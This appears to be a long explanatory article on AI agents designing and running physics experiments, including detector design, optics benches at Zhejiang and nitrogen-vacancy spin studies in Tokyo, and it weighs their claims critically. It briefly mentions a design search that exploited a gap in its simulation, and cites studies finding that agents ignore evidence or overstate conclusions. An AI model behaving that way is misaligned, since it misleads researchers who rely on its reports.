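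*GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) presents an agent that reads a request or a published paper, builds a simulation of the detector and tries out changes. In one test, it designed a calorimeter for electrons. It compared three crystals, chose lead tungstate, and replaced the single block with towers pointing towards the source of the particles. Hill and Ryoo report that this improved the energy resolution by 38.7 percent, from an average error of 2.26 percent to 1.38 percent. However, the errors they list for the single block at the three energies tested average 1.91 percent, which would make the improvement 28 percent. The single block performed better than the towers at the highest energy.

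GRACE's prompt had also listed pointing towers as an option, with a note that CMS, a large detector at CERN, uses them with lead tungstate. In another test, the agent made the iron in a muon detector 50 percent thicker, and the detector became 7.4 times better at rejecting unwanted pions. The prompt had included a suggestion to vary the thickness, and more iron should stop more pions. One design gave a strange result that the agent recorded but did not investigate. In these tests, GRACE set up and ran comparisons of designs without help, which saves work, but it chose among options that people had given it.

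In *QuOptLab*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-6 Astra a simulated optics laboratory with a robot arm and cameras. One task was to measure films about 500 nanometres thick. The agent practised on five samples of known thickness, and the researchers tested its method on twenty others. In its best run, the typical error fell from 2.7 nanometres to 0.26 over six rounds. The equipment stayed the same, and most of the improvement came from a change of method. The agent had been comparing the phase of the interference pattern on and off the film, which gave unstable results, and it switched to measuring the pattern's strength near the film's edge.

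The other task was to redesign the part of a chip that passes light into an optical fibre. After fifteen attempts, the share of light entering the fibre had risen from 85.8 to 92.0 percent, cutting the loss by more than 40 percent. The agent kept the original two-layer structure and changed only its dimensions. Its output showed a bias towards small changes whose effects would be easy to interpret. Urania had no such bias, which helps explain why its layouts were both more original and much harder to understand. Li and colleagues plan to make and measure the best chips.

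Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025) combine the two approaches in AI-Mandel, an agent that generates ideas in quantum physics and turns them into specific experiments. Its ideas include new variations on quantum teleportation.

### Designs that nobody can explain

Logan Wright's prediction that AI will soon design an experiment beyond human understanding has already come true in a weak sense. Krenn told stol.it that for some designs, one can calculate that they work better but not put the reason into words. The gravitational-wave team explained three of its 59 layouts in detail, and Hanks wrote in The Debrief that many of the tricks remained baffling. The light-steering patterns at Sandia work on a real device but also lack a full explanation.

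The stronger claim, that people will never understand some designs, has less support. Physicists did eventually explain the entanglement-swapping layout and the three-kilometre loop. These may have been the easier cases, since people write fewer articles about puzzles that nobody solves. But the results of a layout search are easier to investigate because the simulation contains only physics that people put there, and they can switch parts of it off. Krenn and colleagues did this with the supernova design by making the simulated mirrors infinitely heavy, so that light could not push them. The comparison showed that the pressure of light was amplifying the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. A trick that an agent finds on a real apparatus could be much harder to explain, because nobody can switch off a law of physics there.

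Programs can also make their designs easier to understand. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* reports that Arlt and colleagues trained a language model to write code that generates a whole family of related experiments. A person who reads the code can see the rule that connects the experiments, which is hard to spot in a single layout. Gragera Garcés (2026) writes in *Meta-design* that some of the resulting set-ups produce quantum states for which no design was known.

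Physicists can use a detector's measurements to learn about black holes without a full account of the detector, if it passes enough tests in which they feed it a signal of known size and check the reading. Some physicists would object that a result nobody understands is not yet science. Wengenmayr makes a similar point in *Artificial Inspiration*, arguing that physics aims to understand how things work and that a black box undermines that aim. This is a good objection to an unexplained theory, but it is weaker against an instrument that physicists can test in this way.

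Understanding why a design works is still useful, because tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try. It also helps researchers tell a clever design from one that exploits a gap in the simulation, as happened with Urania when its simulation checked too few frequencies. That risk made Krenn's suspicion of the entanglement-swapping layout reasonable, and resolving that suspicion took a separate calculation and a working experiment in Nanjing.

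## Carrying a long investigation through: the Zhejiang optics experiments

At Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, a single system of language-model agents called the Qiushi Engine has done the reading, theory, measurements and writing-up. For the entanglement-swapping layout, a program, theorists and a laboratory shared the work. The Qiushi Engine's makers described it in April 2026 and launched it in July. People give it an objective, and it plans and carries out the rest, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang University unveils Qiushi Engine in bid to extend AI* (2026).

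The longest study lasted 21.5 hours and used 145.9 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. No current model can take in that much at once, so an agent in the twentieth hour cannot reread everything that came before. The system needs another way to keep track of what it has tried and shown.

### The bench and its scattering plate

A laser beam hits a spatial light modulator, a screen whose pixels delay the light, like the one in the optical neural network. The screen has more than two million pixels, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Qiushi Discovery Engine*, an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems. A filter then turns the delays into a chosen pattern of brightness and phase, which one camera records. The light also passes through a scattering plate, much like frosted glass, and a second camera records the resulting grainy pattern of bright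 and dark spots. A power meter monitors the beam.

The agents control all of this through standard program modules. They run a new experiment by putting a new pattern on the modulator, so nobody has to move a part, and a badly chosen pattern does no lasting harm. The bench therefore meets Logan Wright's condition that every input and output be under machine control.

The spots look random, but the plate scrambles the light in the same way every time. If x_n is the light field at patch n of the modulator, the field at position m on the camera is

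E_m = Σ t_mn x_n

where the sum runs over all the patches. Each field is a complex number, whose size gives the strength of the light and whose angle gives its phase. The numbers t_mn form the plate's transmission matrix, and an experimenter who has measured them can predict what any input will produce.

### Four roles and a note after every step

The system divides the research among four agents. The Lead Investigator plans the study and forms hypotheses, and the Method Builder turns theory into procedures. The Experimentalist runs simulations and measurements and analyses the data. The Critical Reviewer looks for weaknesses in the evidence. One agent acts at each step, either developing ideas, carrying them out or writing them up. These three phases have no fixed order, so the agents can return to experiments if they find a problem while writing.

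Each step ends with a structured note, which the team calls a Meta-Trace record. A note after a successful measurement might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent tried | Focusing light through the plate at one chosen position |
| What it found | A bright spot at that position |
| Evidence | Camera images before and after |
| Limitations | Tested at three positions only; says nothing about sending whole images |
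| Files | The measured matrix and the script that produced the images |
| Next objective | Repeat with fewer patches and see whether the spot gets dimmer |

The next agent starts with its instructions, some recent text and a condensed version of the earlier notes. It gets background knowledge and written procedures only as it needs them. If it needs the details of an old result, it can query one of the supporting agents. These review the history, retrieve knowledge, explore hypotheses, keep track of the study's direction and verify evidence. Each supporting agent works on its own text and returns a short answer, so looking up a measurement from a hundred steps earlier does not fill the main agent's input with old data.

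China Daily describes reasoning sustained over thousands of steps. The longest study had 206 steps, as the term is used here, and 3,242 calls to the language model, so an average step took about 16 calls, 700,000 tokens and a little over six minutes. Reed and colleagues also recommended using a fresh agent for each stretch of work. The Zhejiang system adds fixed headings for the information one agent passes to the next.

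Such notes can also pass on mistakes. If an agent leaves out a caveat, later agents that rely on the note may treat an uncertain result as settled. The heading for limitations and the agent that verifies evidence should reduce this risk. It is hard to tell from three finished studies how much each part of the design helps, because the notes, the roles and the language model were all used together.

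*Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate evidence for giving an agent the job of objecting. It describes another group of agents in Hangzhou, which runs an optical-fibre bench. Its critic may only ask questions, such as what a claim assumes or what result would refute it. The researchers compared this arrangement with the planning agent working alone, with a general reviewer, and with a critic that could offer corrections. The questioning critic led to the most physically consistent explanations and the fewest invalid plans, while the general reviewer mostly made the answers look more complete. The support is modest because the researchers scored the explanations on their own five-point scale and a scientist supervised the questioning.

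### Repeating a published experiment

The Zhejiang team began with a known result, giving the agents a short prompt, a description of the bench and a well-known paper in which physicists measured a transmission matrix and used it to focus light through a scattering material. Those physicists had used different equipment, so the agents had to work out which parts of the method to keep.

To focus light, the modulator makes the contributions from every patch arrive at one position in phase. Suppose 256 patches each contribute a field of strength 1. With random phases, the average brightness is 256. If the modulator cancels the phase that the plate adds to each contribution, the fields add up to 256 and the brightness is 256², a gain of 256. Real gains are lower because the contributions differ in strength and the measurements contain noise.

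The agents measured a matrix with 256 inputs and 256 outputs and reached a gain of 25.59. The gain rose with the number of patches they controlled, as it should if the fields arrive in step. The reviewing agent then checked whether the data also supported a stronger claim, that the bench could recover whole images or patterns sent through the plate. It limited the claim to what the focusing data supported, and the agents ran a further test on the bench. After they improved the arrangement of the reference light, the gain reached 46.1.

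The study took 50 steps and 366 minutes. According to China Daily, the team estimated that researchers would usually need several weeks for a task that took about six hours, apparently this one, but nobody timed a person on the same bench. The agents on the fibre bench did a similar job in 38 steps, adapting a published imaging method to their equipment. There, the researchers collected most of the data by hand after a small trial had worked.

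### Turning a theory of coherence into a measurement

For the next study, the agents had a theory paper on the coherence of light but no experimental procedure to copy. Ideal laser light consists of a single wave pattern, while less coherent light is a mixture of several independent ones. Physicists can describe the light by listing each pattern's share of the power, largest first, which gives (1, 0, 0) for ideal laser light.

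One list is more coherent than another if its largest share is at least as big, its two largest shares add up to at least as much, and so on down the list. By this rule, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is more coherent than (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Some pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a larger first share than (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but its first two shares add up to 0.8, while the other list's add up to 0.9.

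An experimenter can control how much light gets through a material by matching the patterns to channels that transmit well or badly. The theory predicts that less coherent light gives less control, so its range of possible transmissions lies inside the range for more coherent light. Take a material whose three channels transmit 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of the light. Matching the largest share to the best channel gives the most transmission, and matching it to the worst gives the least:

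| Shares of the power | Least transmitted | Most transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

The second range lies inside the first, as predicted. The last two overlap, and neither contains the other.

The agents could not use the camera's raw reading directly as the transmission because it included reference light. The bench also produces only coherent light. They therefore measured a matrix with 16 inputs, built several transmission calculations from it, and computed the mixtures as weighted sums. For every pair with a definite order, the narrower range lay inside the wider one. For the pairs without an order, the ranges overlapped only partly in at least one of the calculations. The study took 38 steps, 176 minutes and 22 million tokens.

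The team calls this the first experimental validation of the prediction. That seems too strong, because the calculation could hardly have come out otherwise. Call the three transmissions τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, from best to worst, and let S₁ be the largest share and S₂ the sum of the two largest. The most that can get through is

S₁(τ₁ − τ₂) + S₂(τ₂ − τ₃) + τ₃

Neither bracket can be negative, so a more coherent list, which has larger sums, can never give a smaller maximum. A similar formula shows that it can never give a larger minimum. The ranges will therefore nest for any matrix, even a badly measured one. Sending partially coherent light through the plate and measuring its power would have been a real test. So would checking a prediction that a rival explanation contradicts, which agents had to deal with in experiments on spins in diamond. The agents did show that they could read an abstract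 theory, notice why the obvious measurement would not work on this bench and find a workable substitute in three hours.

### The open-ended study

In the longest study, the prompt gave only a theme, optical computing for artificial intelligence. The agents developed four directions in turn. In steps 1 to 38, they used the plate to turn a single input into a distinctive pattern of spots. The team calls each input a token, by analogy with the pieces of text in a language model. At step 39, the agents judged this too close to established methods, in which a random scattering material produces features for a simple program to learn from.

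They then looked at what the bench could do. It could add two light fields, the plate would mix them, and the camera would record the square of the total. They reasoned that two inputs shown together should leave a term in the camera image that depends on both. They spent steps 39 to 71 on this idea, steps 72 to 162 on two further directions that varied the kind and scale of the interaction, and steps 163 to 206 on refining the two-input idea.

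The term can be separated from the rest of the image with four exposures. Let E₁ and E₂ be the fields that the two inputs produce at one position on the camera, and let φ be an extra phase that the modulator adds to the second. The camera records the brightness

I(φ) = |E₁ + e^(iφ)E₂|² = |E₁|² + |E₂|² + E₁E₂\*e^(−iφ) + E₁\*E₂e^(iφ)

where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, the same number with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. The first two terms depend on one input each. Multiplying everything by e^(iφ) gives

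I(φ)e^(iφ) = (|E₁|² + |E₂|²)e^(iφ) + E₁E₂\* + E₁\*E₂e^(2iφ)

Averaging over φ = 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees leaves only E₁E₂\*. The factor e^(iφ) takes the values 1, i, −1 and −i, which add up to zero, and e^(2iφ) takes the values 1, −1, 1 and −1, which also add up to zero.

With E₁ = 2 and E₂ = 1 + i, the four exposures are:

| φ | Total field | Brightness | Brightness × e^(iφ) |
|---|---|---|---|
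| 0° | 3 + i | 10 | 10 |
| 90° | 1 + i | 2 | 2i |
| 180° | 1 − i | 2 | −2 |
| 270° | 3 − i | 10 | −10i |

The last column adds up to 8 − 8i, and a quarter of that is 2 − 2i. Multiplying E₁ by the conjugate of E₂ directly gives 2(1 − i), the same answer. Swapping the two inputs gives 2 + 2i, so the measurement also records which input came first. On the real bench, the agents also subtracted a measurement taken with a blank pattern to remove background.

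### The resemblance to attention

The team compares this product to a step in the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In the step called attention, the network works out how relevant each token is to every other. It describes two tokens by lists of numbers, **x** and **y**, multiplies each list by a matrix learned in training, and combines the results into a score:

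s = (W_Q **x**) · (W_K **y**)

The score is bilinear, meaning that doubling either list doubles the score. On the bench, the plate's transmission matrix takes the place of the learned ones, and the product at camera position m is

B_m = (Σ t_mn x_n)(Σ t_mn y_n)\*

Doubling either input doubles this product too, which is why the team calls the effect an optical bilinear interaction. The effect only partly resembles attention in a Transformer. A Transformer learns two different matrices that suit its task, whereas the plate applies the same fixed, random mixing to both inputs. Attention also adds the products into a single score, converts the scores into weights and uses the weights to combine information from the tokens. The bench only supplies a separate product at each camera position, and a computer would have to learn how to combine them.

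The agents tested the products on two small problems. One used four tokens and the XOR relation, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A program that only adds separate contributions from the two inputs cannot compute XOR. If inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, the program's outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but XOR requires totals of 0 and 2. Including the product ab makes XOR computable, since a + b − 2ab is 1 exactly when a and b differ. With the measured products, a simple linear program could identify both the pair of tokens it had received and whether the relation held.

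The other test used eight tokens grouped into categories. From the optical products, a linear program could identify a pair of tokens, tell whether the two shared a category, and tell which categories were involved. Placing the two tokens' descriptions side by side failed on one of these tasks, as did a digital product based on brightness alone.

These comparisons show that the products carry information about pairs, but not that light is needed to get it. The digital product used only brightness, while the optical one also used phase, and a computer given both fields could multiply them just as well. The team presents faster and more efficient hardware as a possible future benefit, but for now measuring every product optically would be slower than calculating it. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million ordered pairs. At four exposures per pair and 60 patterns a second, a common rate for liquid-crystal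 modulators, measuring them all would take 18.5 hours. Measuring each token's field once against a fixed reference would take 4,000 exposures, or just over a minute, and a computer could then calculate every product. Useful hardware would have to process a great many pairs at once.

### How new the mechanism is

The Zhejiang team describes the result as a nontrivial physical mechanism that nobody had reported before. The underlying physics is textbook optics. When two coherent fields overlap, the brightness contains a term that depends on both. Stepping the phase to isolate that term is also routine, and Zeng and colleagues did it with about 7,500 input patterns just to calibrate their fibre.

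In 2019 Ryan Hamerly and colleagues proposed large optical neural networks that multiply signals in this way, by letting two beams interfere on a detector. The Zhejiang paper cites their work.

The combination may be new. In a transmission matrix measurement, one of the two overlapping fields is a fixed reference that serves only to reveal the phase of the other. The agents replaced the reference with a second input, which turned a method for measuring the plate into a way to compare two tokens at many camera positions at once. The idea is neat and would make a reasonable student paper. But it is a new use of a known effect, and calling it a "mechanism" makes it sound like a discovery about how light behaves.

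Zeng and colleagues asked the agents on the fibre bench what else the system could do, and the agents proposed a related idea, using scattered light as a code for identifying objects. It relied on the same three ingredients: overlapping coherent fields, random mixing and a detector that records the square. A program that read the code recognised 77 percent of handwritten digits and 83 percent of pictures of clothing. Zeng and colleagues do not yet claim that their system invents new physical laws. Two groups of agents, working on similar benches built by people, arrived at similar ideas, which suggests that the bench has a good deal of influence on what agents think of.

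People chose the theme and the agents came up with the four directions, but in its main account the team does not say who picked the two-input idea for the last 44 steps. The team describes the exploration as autonomous and writes only that the direction "is selected". If a person made that choice, human judgement about which of four results was worth pursuing shaped the outcome, although the agents still invented the idea and carried out the experiments. The team told China Daily that researchers remain responsible for setting objectives, reviewing evidence and validating conclusions.

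### Assessments from outside

Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the optical experiment. The Scripps catalogue lists no released code and no papers about the system other than the team's own. Any optics laboratory with a modulator, a scattering plate and a camera could check the four-exposure measurement, and it would almost certainly work, since it follows from standard physics. Repeating the research process is harder. Another group would need the software, and would have to run it several times from the same prompt, because one success is little evidence of how often it produces something worthwhile.

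The closest thing to an independent assessment is *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a test from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its 40 tasks cover ten scientific fields, and each is based on a published paper that the system cannot see. The system receives a question, related literature and raw data, and must write code, analyse the data and produce a report. A score of 50 means its work is as good as the hidden paper. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. A much simpler harness around Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 20.7, so elaborate software does not guarantee a better score.

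In July the Qiushi Engine took first place. Bela reported the ranking in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI agent Qiushi Engine outperforms Anthropic's Claude Code in autonomous research*, along with the caution that the system could not yet make discoveries reliably. According to *Chinese AI*, a summary of the article by the university UDLAP's Observatorio Global, the engine ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and was the only entry with an overall score above 30. Some of this clear lead may come from the language model rather than from the notes and roles. Newer models have come out since, so the scores are already dated.

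The test uses existing data and no instruments, so it cannot confirm anything about the optical bench, but its results are relevant to interpreting the three studies. Agents in the test often followed the wrong experimental procedure, drew conclusions that did not match the evidence, or missed the main scientific point of the original work. The coherence study comes close to the second fault, because its measurements were sound but could not support its claim of validation.

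## Testing a prediction against rival explanations: spins in diamond

The coherence study at Zhejiang lacked a test in which the theory and its rivals predict different results. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Institute of Science Tokyo that designed such a test for their own theorem. The agents rejected their first design because a simpler method would have predicted the same result. They also classed their first full run as inconclusive, although its results agreed with the theorem.

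### Spins that respond unequally

A nitrogen-vacancy centre is a flaw in diamond where a nitrogen atom replaces a carbon atom next to an empty site. The electrons there have a spin, a magnetic property with a few possible states. The centre glows red under green light, most brightly in one spin state, and the green light also returns the spin to that state. A microwave pulse of the right frequency moves the spin towards a darker state. A computer can therefore reset, drive and read the spins at room temperature with a laser, a microwave source and a light detector.

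The Tokyo diamond had about 4.5 of these centres per million atoms, or roughly 800,000 in a cubic micrometre, so the detector collects light from many spins at once. Each spin has a slightly different frequency and receives a slightly different microwave strength, so the same pulse turns some too far and others not far enough.

An exaggerated example shows why this makes prediction hard. In one diamond, a pulse turns every spin by 90 degrees, which gives each an even chance of leaving the bright state. In another, the pulse turns half the spins by 60 degrees, giving them a 25 percent chance, and half by 120 degrees, giving them a 75 percent chance. The average is 50 percent in both diamonds, so measuring after one pulse does not distinguish them. After a second identical pulse, all the spins in the first diamond have left the bright state, but only 75 percent of those in the second have.

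In *Gate Synthesis in Dephasing-Limited Nitrogen-Vacancy Ensembles* (2026), such errors built up over repeated standard pulses and soon drove the spins away from their ideal behaviour. An experimenter can also vary the phase of each pulse, which creates far more sequences than anyone could measure. The Tokyo agents asked how many they would have to measure to predict all the others without first working out how the errors vary from spin to spin.

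### Agents that check one another's work

The researchers assembled the apparatus, described its capabilities to the agents, and gave a safety agent fixed limits on quantities such as voltage and power. They also designed the agents' roles, so the arrangement in which agents criticise one another came from people. The main roles were:

| Role | Language model | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers | GPT-5.6 | Suggest research questions without seeing one another's |
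| Lead agent | GPT-6 | Chooses the question, develops the theory, judges designs and results |
| Computational researcher | GPT-6 Astra | Checks the mathematics and runs simulations on a supercomputer |
| Experimentalist | Claude Fable 5 | Writes the control software and makes the measurements |
| Manager | Claude Opus 5 | Passes documents between agents and helps plan the experiment |

Other agents reviewed the finished manuscript, without access to the raw data or the earlier discussions.

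*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives a good reason to separate the author of a claim from its critic. It reports that language models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from elsewhere. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across the models tested. *MARCH* (2026), which Mansouri and colleagues cite, goes further by hiding the original answer from the checker, which answers the same questions from the source documents.

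Evidence that separation works is mixed, however. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. A fresh session found 27 percent, and a single review in the session that had produced the work found 28 percent. The fresh session clearly outperformed only a second review in the original session, which found 23 percent and raised more false alarms.

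The quality of the model may matter more than dividing the work into roles. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs on simulated scientific tasks. In 68 percent of the records, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5 percent. The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and the Tokyo models are much newer. But Mansouri and colleagues did not give the same problem to a single agent, so they cannot show how much the roles contributed.

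The separation in Tokyo was also incomplete. The lead agent developed the theorem, set the criteria for testing it and judged the result.

### Seventy-five rejected questions

Each proposer had to find a problem in information science that depended on physics and that the diamond apparatus could test. The system started ten proposers at a time and sent the lead agent the first five proposals to arrive. This kept the lead agent's input short, but it favoured speed over quality.

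The lead agent accepted no proposals from the first 17 batches, and rejected 75 in about 30 hours. Some repeated known results or contained logical errors. Others were too trivial or narrow to matter, or could not practically be tested with the available equipment.

Many proposals were also variations on the same few ideas, although the proposers could not see one another's work. After twelve assessments without a winner, the manager listed the ideas that kept failing and told new proposers to avoid them. Those ideas had accounted for 52 of the 56 fresh proposals. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

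This repetition is a general problem. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated research ideas with human papers from the same research areas. The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less varied in meaning, by their measure. Ideas from different language models also overlapped, so adding proposers or mixing models may not help much. A list of banned ideas is an easy way to make proposals different, but it doesn't necessarily make them better.

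The question that the lead agent finally accepted was a reworked version of a rejected proposal. The lead agent had named that proposal the best starting point, and new proposers received it along with the full criticism. One proposer replaced an approximation with a formula that covered the whole pulse sequence. It is therefore unclear how much the ban contributed to the final choice.

### How many measurements are enough

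The agents considered pulses that differ only in phase, and assumed that each spin responds to every pulse in a sequence with the same error. A complex number a describes that response. Its squared size, r = |a|², is the chance that one pulse leaves the spin in the bright state. For two pulses whose phases differ by θ, the chance of ending in the bright state is

r² + (1 − r)² − 2(1 − r)(u cos θ + v sin θ)

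where u and v are the real and imaginary parts of a². Averaged over all the spins, this is a fixed level plus some amount of cos θ and some amount of sin θ. Measurements at three values of θ determine those three numbers, and therefore the signal at every other θ. Suppose the averages at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The level is their mean, 0.5. Since 60 degrees is opposite 240, the signal there must be as far below the level as 0.8 is above it, which gives 0.2.

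The experimenter also has to measure the signal with no pulses and with one pulse, which brings the total to five settings for sequences of up to two pulses. The lead agent proved that the total for sequences of up to L pulses is L² + 1.

One half of the proof shows that L² + 1 settings are enough, because the response to any sequence of up to L pulses is a weighted sum of the responses to L² + 1 suitably chosen sequences. The weights are the same for every spin, so the sum also holds for the average over any mixture of spins. The weights add up to one, so a constant background in the signal does not cause an error in the prediction. Raising the maximum length from L − 1 to L pulses adds 2L − 1 settings, so the total for three pulses is 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 10.

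The other half shows that fewer settings are not always enough. In the two-pulse case, suppose an experimenter measures only θ = 0 and 180 degrees, along with no pulses and one pulse. Take two diamonds in which every spin has r = ½, with a² = i/2 in one and −i/2 in the other. The spins' frequencies are above the microwave frequency in one diamond and equally far below it in the other. All four measurements are the same for both diamonds. At θ = 90 degrees, however, one diamond has no spins left in the bright state and the other has all of them there, so no formula based on the four measurements could predict both results. The lead agent proved that with fewer than L² + 1 settings, there are always two possible collections of spins that give the same measurements but differ in the result to be predicted.

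The accepted proposal had established only that 8L² + 6L + 1 settings would be enough for sequences of up to L pulses, which is 91 for three pulses. The new result reduces this to 10 and shows that 10 is the minimum. The improvement is smaller than the comparison with 91 suggests, because five phases per pulse are enough to capture how the signal varies, and with the first phase fixed there are only 32 such sequences of up to three pulses. An experimenter could measure them all. The reduction is more useful for longer sequences. There are 3,907 five-phase sequences of up to six pulses, and 37 settings are enough to predict every one.

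The computational researcher reproduced the symbolic checks and confirmed the counts for five and six pulses. The lead agent also asked what would happen if a spin's error changed during a sequence, as it might if the local magnetic field fluctuated. The computational researcher simulated six-pulse sequences with one hidden rotation after the third, fourth or fifth pulse. It calculated 252,620 exact bounds on the possible errors. For rotations of up to about 1.2 degrees, the prediction error stayed close to the random variation in the photon count.

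That limit assumes 88 billion measurements, which would take about 53 days at the real instrument's speed. A shorter experiment would have more random variation, so a larger rotation could go unnoticed. The test also covered only one kind of disturbance, occurring at most once per sequence.

### An experiment that interpolation would get wrong

The agents considered sequences of up to three pulses. Their first design used nine three-pulse settings and five shorter sequences to predict four other three-pulse signals, called the targets. The lead agent rejected this design because the nine settings formed a complete grid of phases. Ordinary Fourier interpolation, which fits a sum of waves through the measured points, could have predicted all four targets from that grid without the theorem. The manager suggested redesigning the experiment instead of abandoning it.

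The new design used only five three-pulse settings, along with the five shorter sequences. Working through the formula for three pulses shows why this makes a difference. The signal is a sum of six known patterns in the phases, each with an unknown size, and five measurements cannot determine six sizes. But two of those sizes are the averages, over all the spins, of

r³ + 3r(1 − r)² and 2r(1 − r)²

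The shorter sequences give the averages of r and r². Only the average of r³ is then unknown, so either size determines the other.

The agents compared the theorem with two interpolation methods that used only the five three-pulse settings. They summarised the four targets in a single number, the contrast

S = (−T₁ + T₂ + T₃ − T₄) / 4

which cancels any constant background. Both interpolation methods predict zero, whatever the five settings show. The theorem predicts a value that depends on the measurements.

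The rivals were rather weak because they could not use the shorter sequences. A conventional simulation that fitted all ten settings well should give nearly the same answer as the theorem, since both follow from the standard quantum mechanics of a two-state spin. The experiment could therefore show that short sequences help to predict longer ones in this diamond and that the pulse errors stay constant enough for the method to work, but not that established physics was wrong. Whether the theorem counts as a new physical model is a separate question.

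### A run that agreed with the theorem and still failed

Before the main run, the lead agent fixed the formula for the prediction and ten accuracy criteria. Two criteria set upper and lower limits on the measured contrast, which had to be within 20 percent of the prediction. The other eight set upper and lower limits for each target, which could differ from its own predicted value by up to 30 percent of the predicted contrast. The computational researcher tested these rules on 20,000 simulated runs for each of several cases, including one in which a target had the wrong phase.

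The run also had to pass controls. Adding the same phase to every pulse should leave the signal unchanged, because only the differences between phases matter. A sequence with no pulses should give the same signal as a measurement with the microwaves switched off. If any control failed, the result would be inconclusive, however well the prediction matched the data.

The first run lasted six hours and met all ten accuracy criteria, but the signals changed when the agents added the same phase to every pulse. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6 percent over the morning. It had also jumped by 2.9 percent at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights.

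The measurements had alternated every ten minutes between two programs that added different phases. If the signal had risen steadily by 7.6 percent over the 36 turns, it would have averaged about 0.2 percent higher under the second program than under the first, because the second always ran later. The lead agent had first proposed randomised 66-second cycles, which would have been less vulnerable to drift, but it adopted the slower schedule after a discussion with the manager.

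The drift probably did less harm to the main comparison because each program measured both the calibration settings and the targets. An experimenter who wanted a positive result could have argued, perhaps correctly, that the drift cancelled out, but under the rules the run was still inconclusive.

The agents changed the measurement procedure but kept the acceptance criteria. A short pilot run that switched between the programs every 30 seconds failed the phase checks again. The experimentalist then put both sets of phases into one program, which alternated between them on successive passes through the sequences, and a second pilot passed. The final run used this method for another six hours, with the sequence orders randomised.

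This time the experiment met all the accuracy criteria and passed all the controls. The contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot (one cycle of pulses and readout). The theorem had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and both interpolation methods had predicted zero.

### What fixed criteria achieved, and what one apparatus cannot show

Agents can produce many analyses quickly, which makes it easy to find one that supports a preferred conclusion. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same health survey and opposite goals. One found a statistically significant link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other found no link. Both used defensible methods. The Tokyo agents had much less freedom to choose an analysis that way, because they had fixed the formula, the tolerances and the consequences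 of a failed control before the main run.

Scientific judgement went into writing a rule under which a failed control overrode a good match, and into keeping to that rule when the procedure changed. Mansouri and colleagues present the rejection of the first run as a sign of scientific judgement, but that rejection followed automatically from the rule.

The agents also knew roughly what to expect from the final run, because a preliminary measurement and the first run had already tested the same relation. They locked the numerical predictions after collecting the final data but before calculating any target's average. A prediction made before any related measurement would be more convincing, but the fixed formula left little room to adjust the answer. The tolerances were generous, but the contrast matched the prediction to within 1 percent, much closer than they required.

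The measurements come from one diamond and four targets, with no more than three pulses. They support the claim that ten settings are sufficient but do not test whether ten are necessary, a mathematical claim about every possible collection of spins. A particular diamond with simple errors might need fewer. Fa and Culjak recall the statistician Ronald Fisher's warning that no isolated experiment can establish a natural phenomenon. Another laboratory would have different sources of drift, and might find errors that change too much between pulses.

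The Tokyo data are available only on request. The team has released open-source software for running the whole process, but not the prompts used in this study. Another group could try the approach but could not repeat the agents' work exactly.

Gomez and colleagues arranged a stronger independent check for HERA, their agent for measuring quantum devices. A human expert first determined how the carbon layers in two graphene devices were stacked, then sealed the conclusions so that neither HERA nor its operator knew them. HERA reached the same conclusion as the expert on each device, with the same level of confidence. A protocol written in advance specified how to compare the answers and required the team to publish every session, including any failures.

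In a later test without most of HERA's knowledge base, one model again agreed with the expert about the stacking, but two of its four lines of evidence were wrong. The first Tokyo run had also shown that a matching answer does not guarantee a sound experiment.

### Calculating the expected signal first

*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studied single nitrogen-vacancy centres at MIT. The agent had to find a suitable centre, measure its dephasing time and look for nearby atoms of carbon-13, a form of carbon with a magnetic nucleus. Before each measurement, it recorded the expected signal, the likely noise and how it would interpret the result. People set the agent's goal, whereas the Tokyo agents chose their own question.

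During an 18.9-hour experiment, the agent found a weak oscillation that might have come from carbon-13. It then designed a further measurement that nobody had requested. From the magnetic field, it calculated that carbon-13 should respond at about 384.6 kilohertz, and it found a response close to the corresponding pulse timing. The agent concluded only that carbon-13 was probably nearby.

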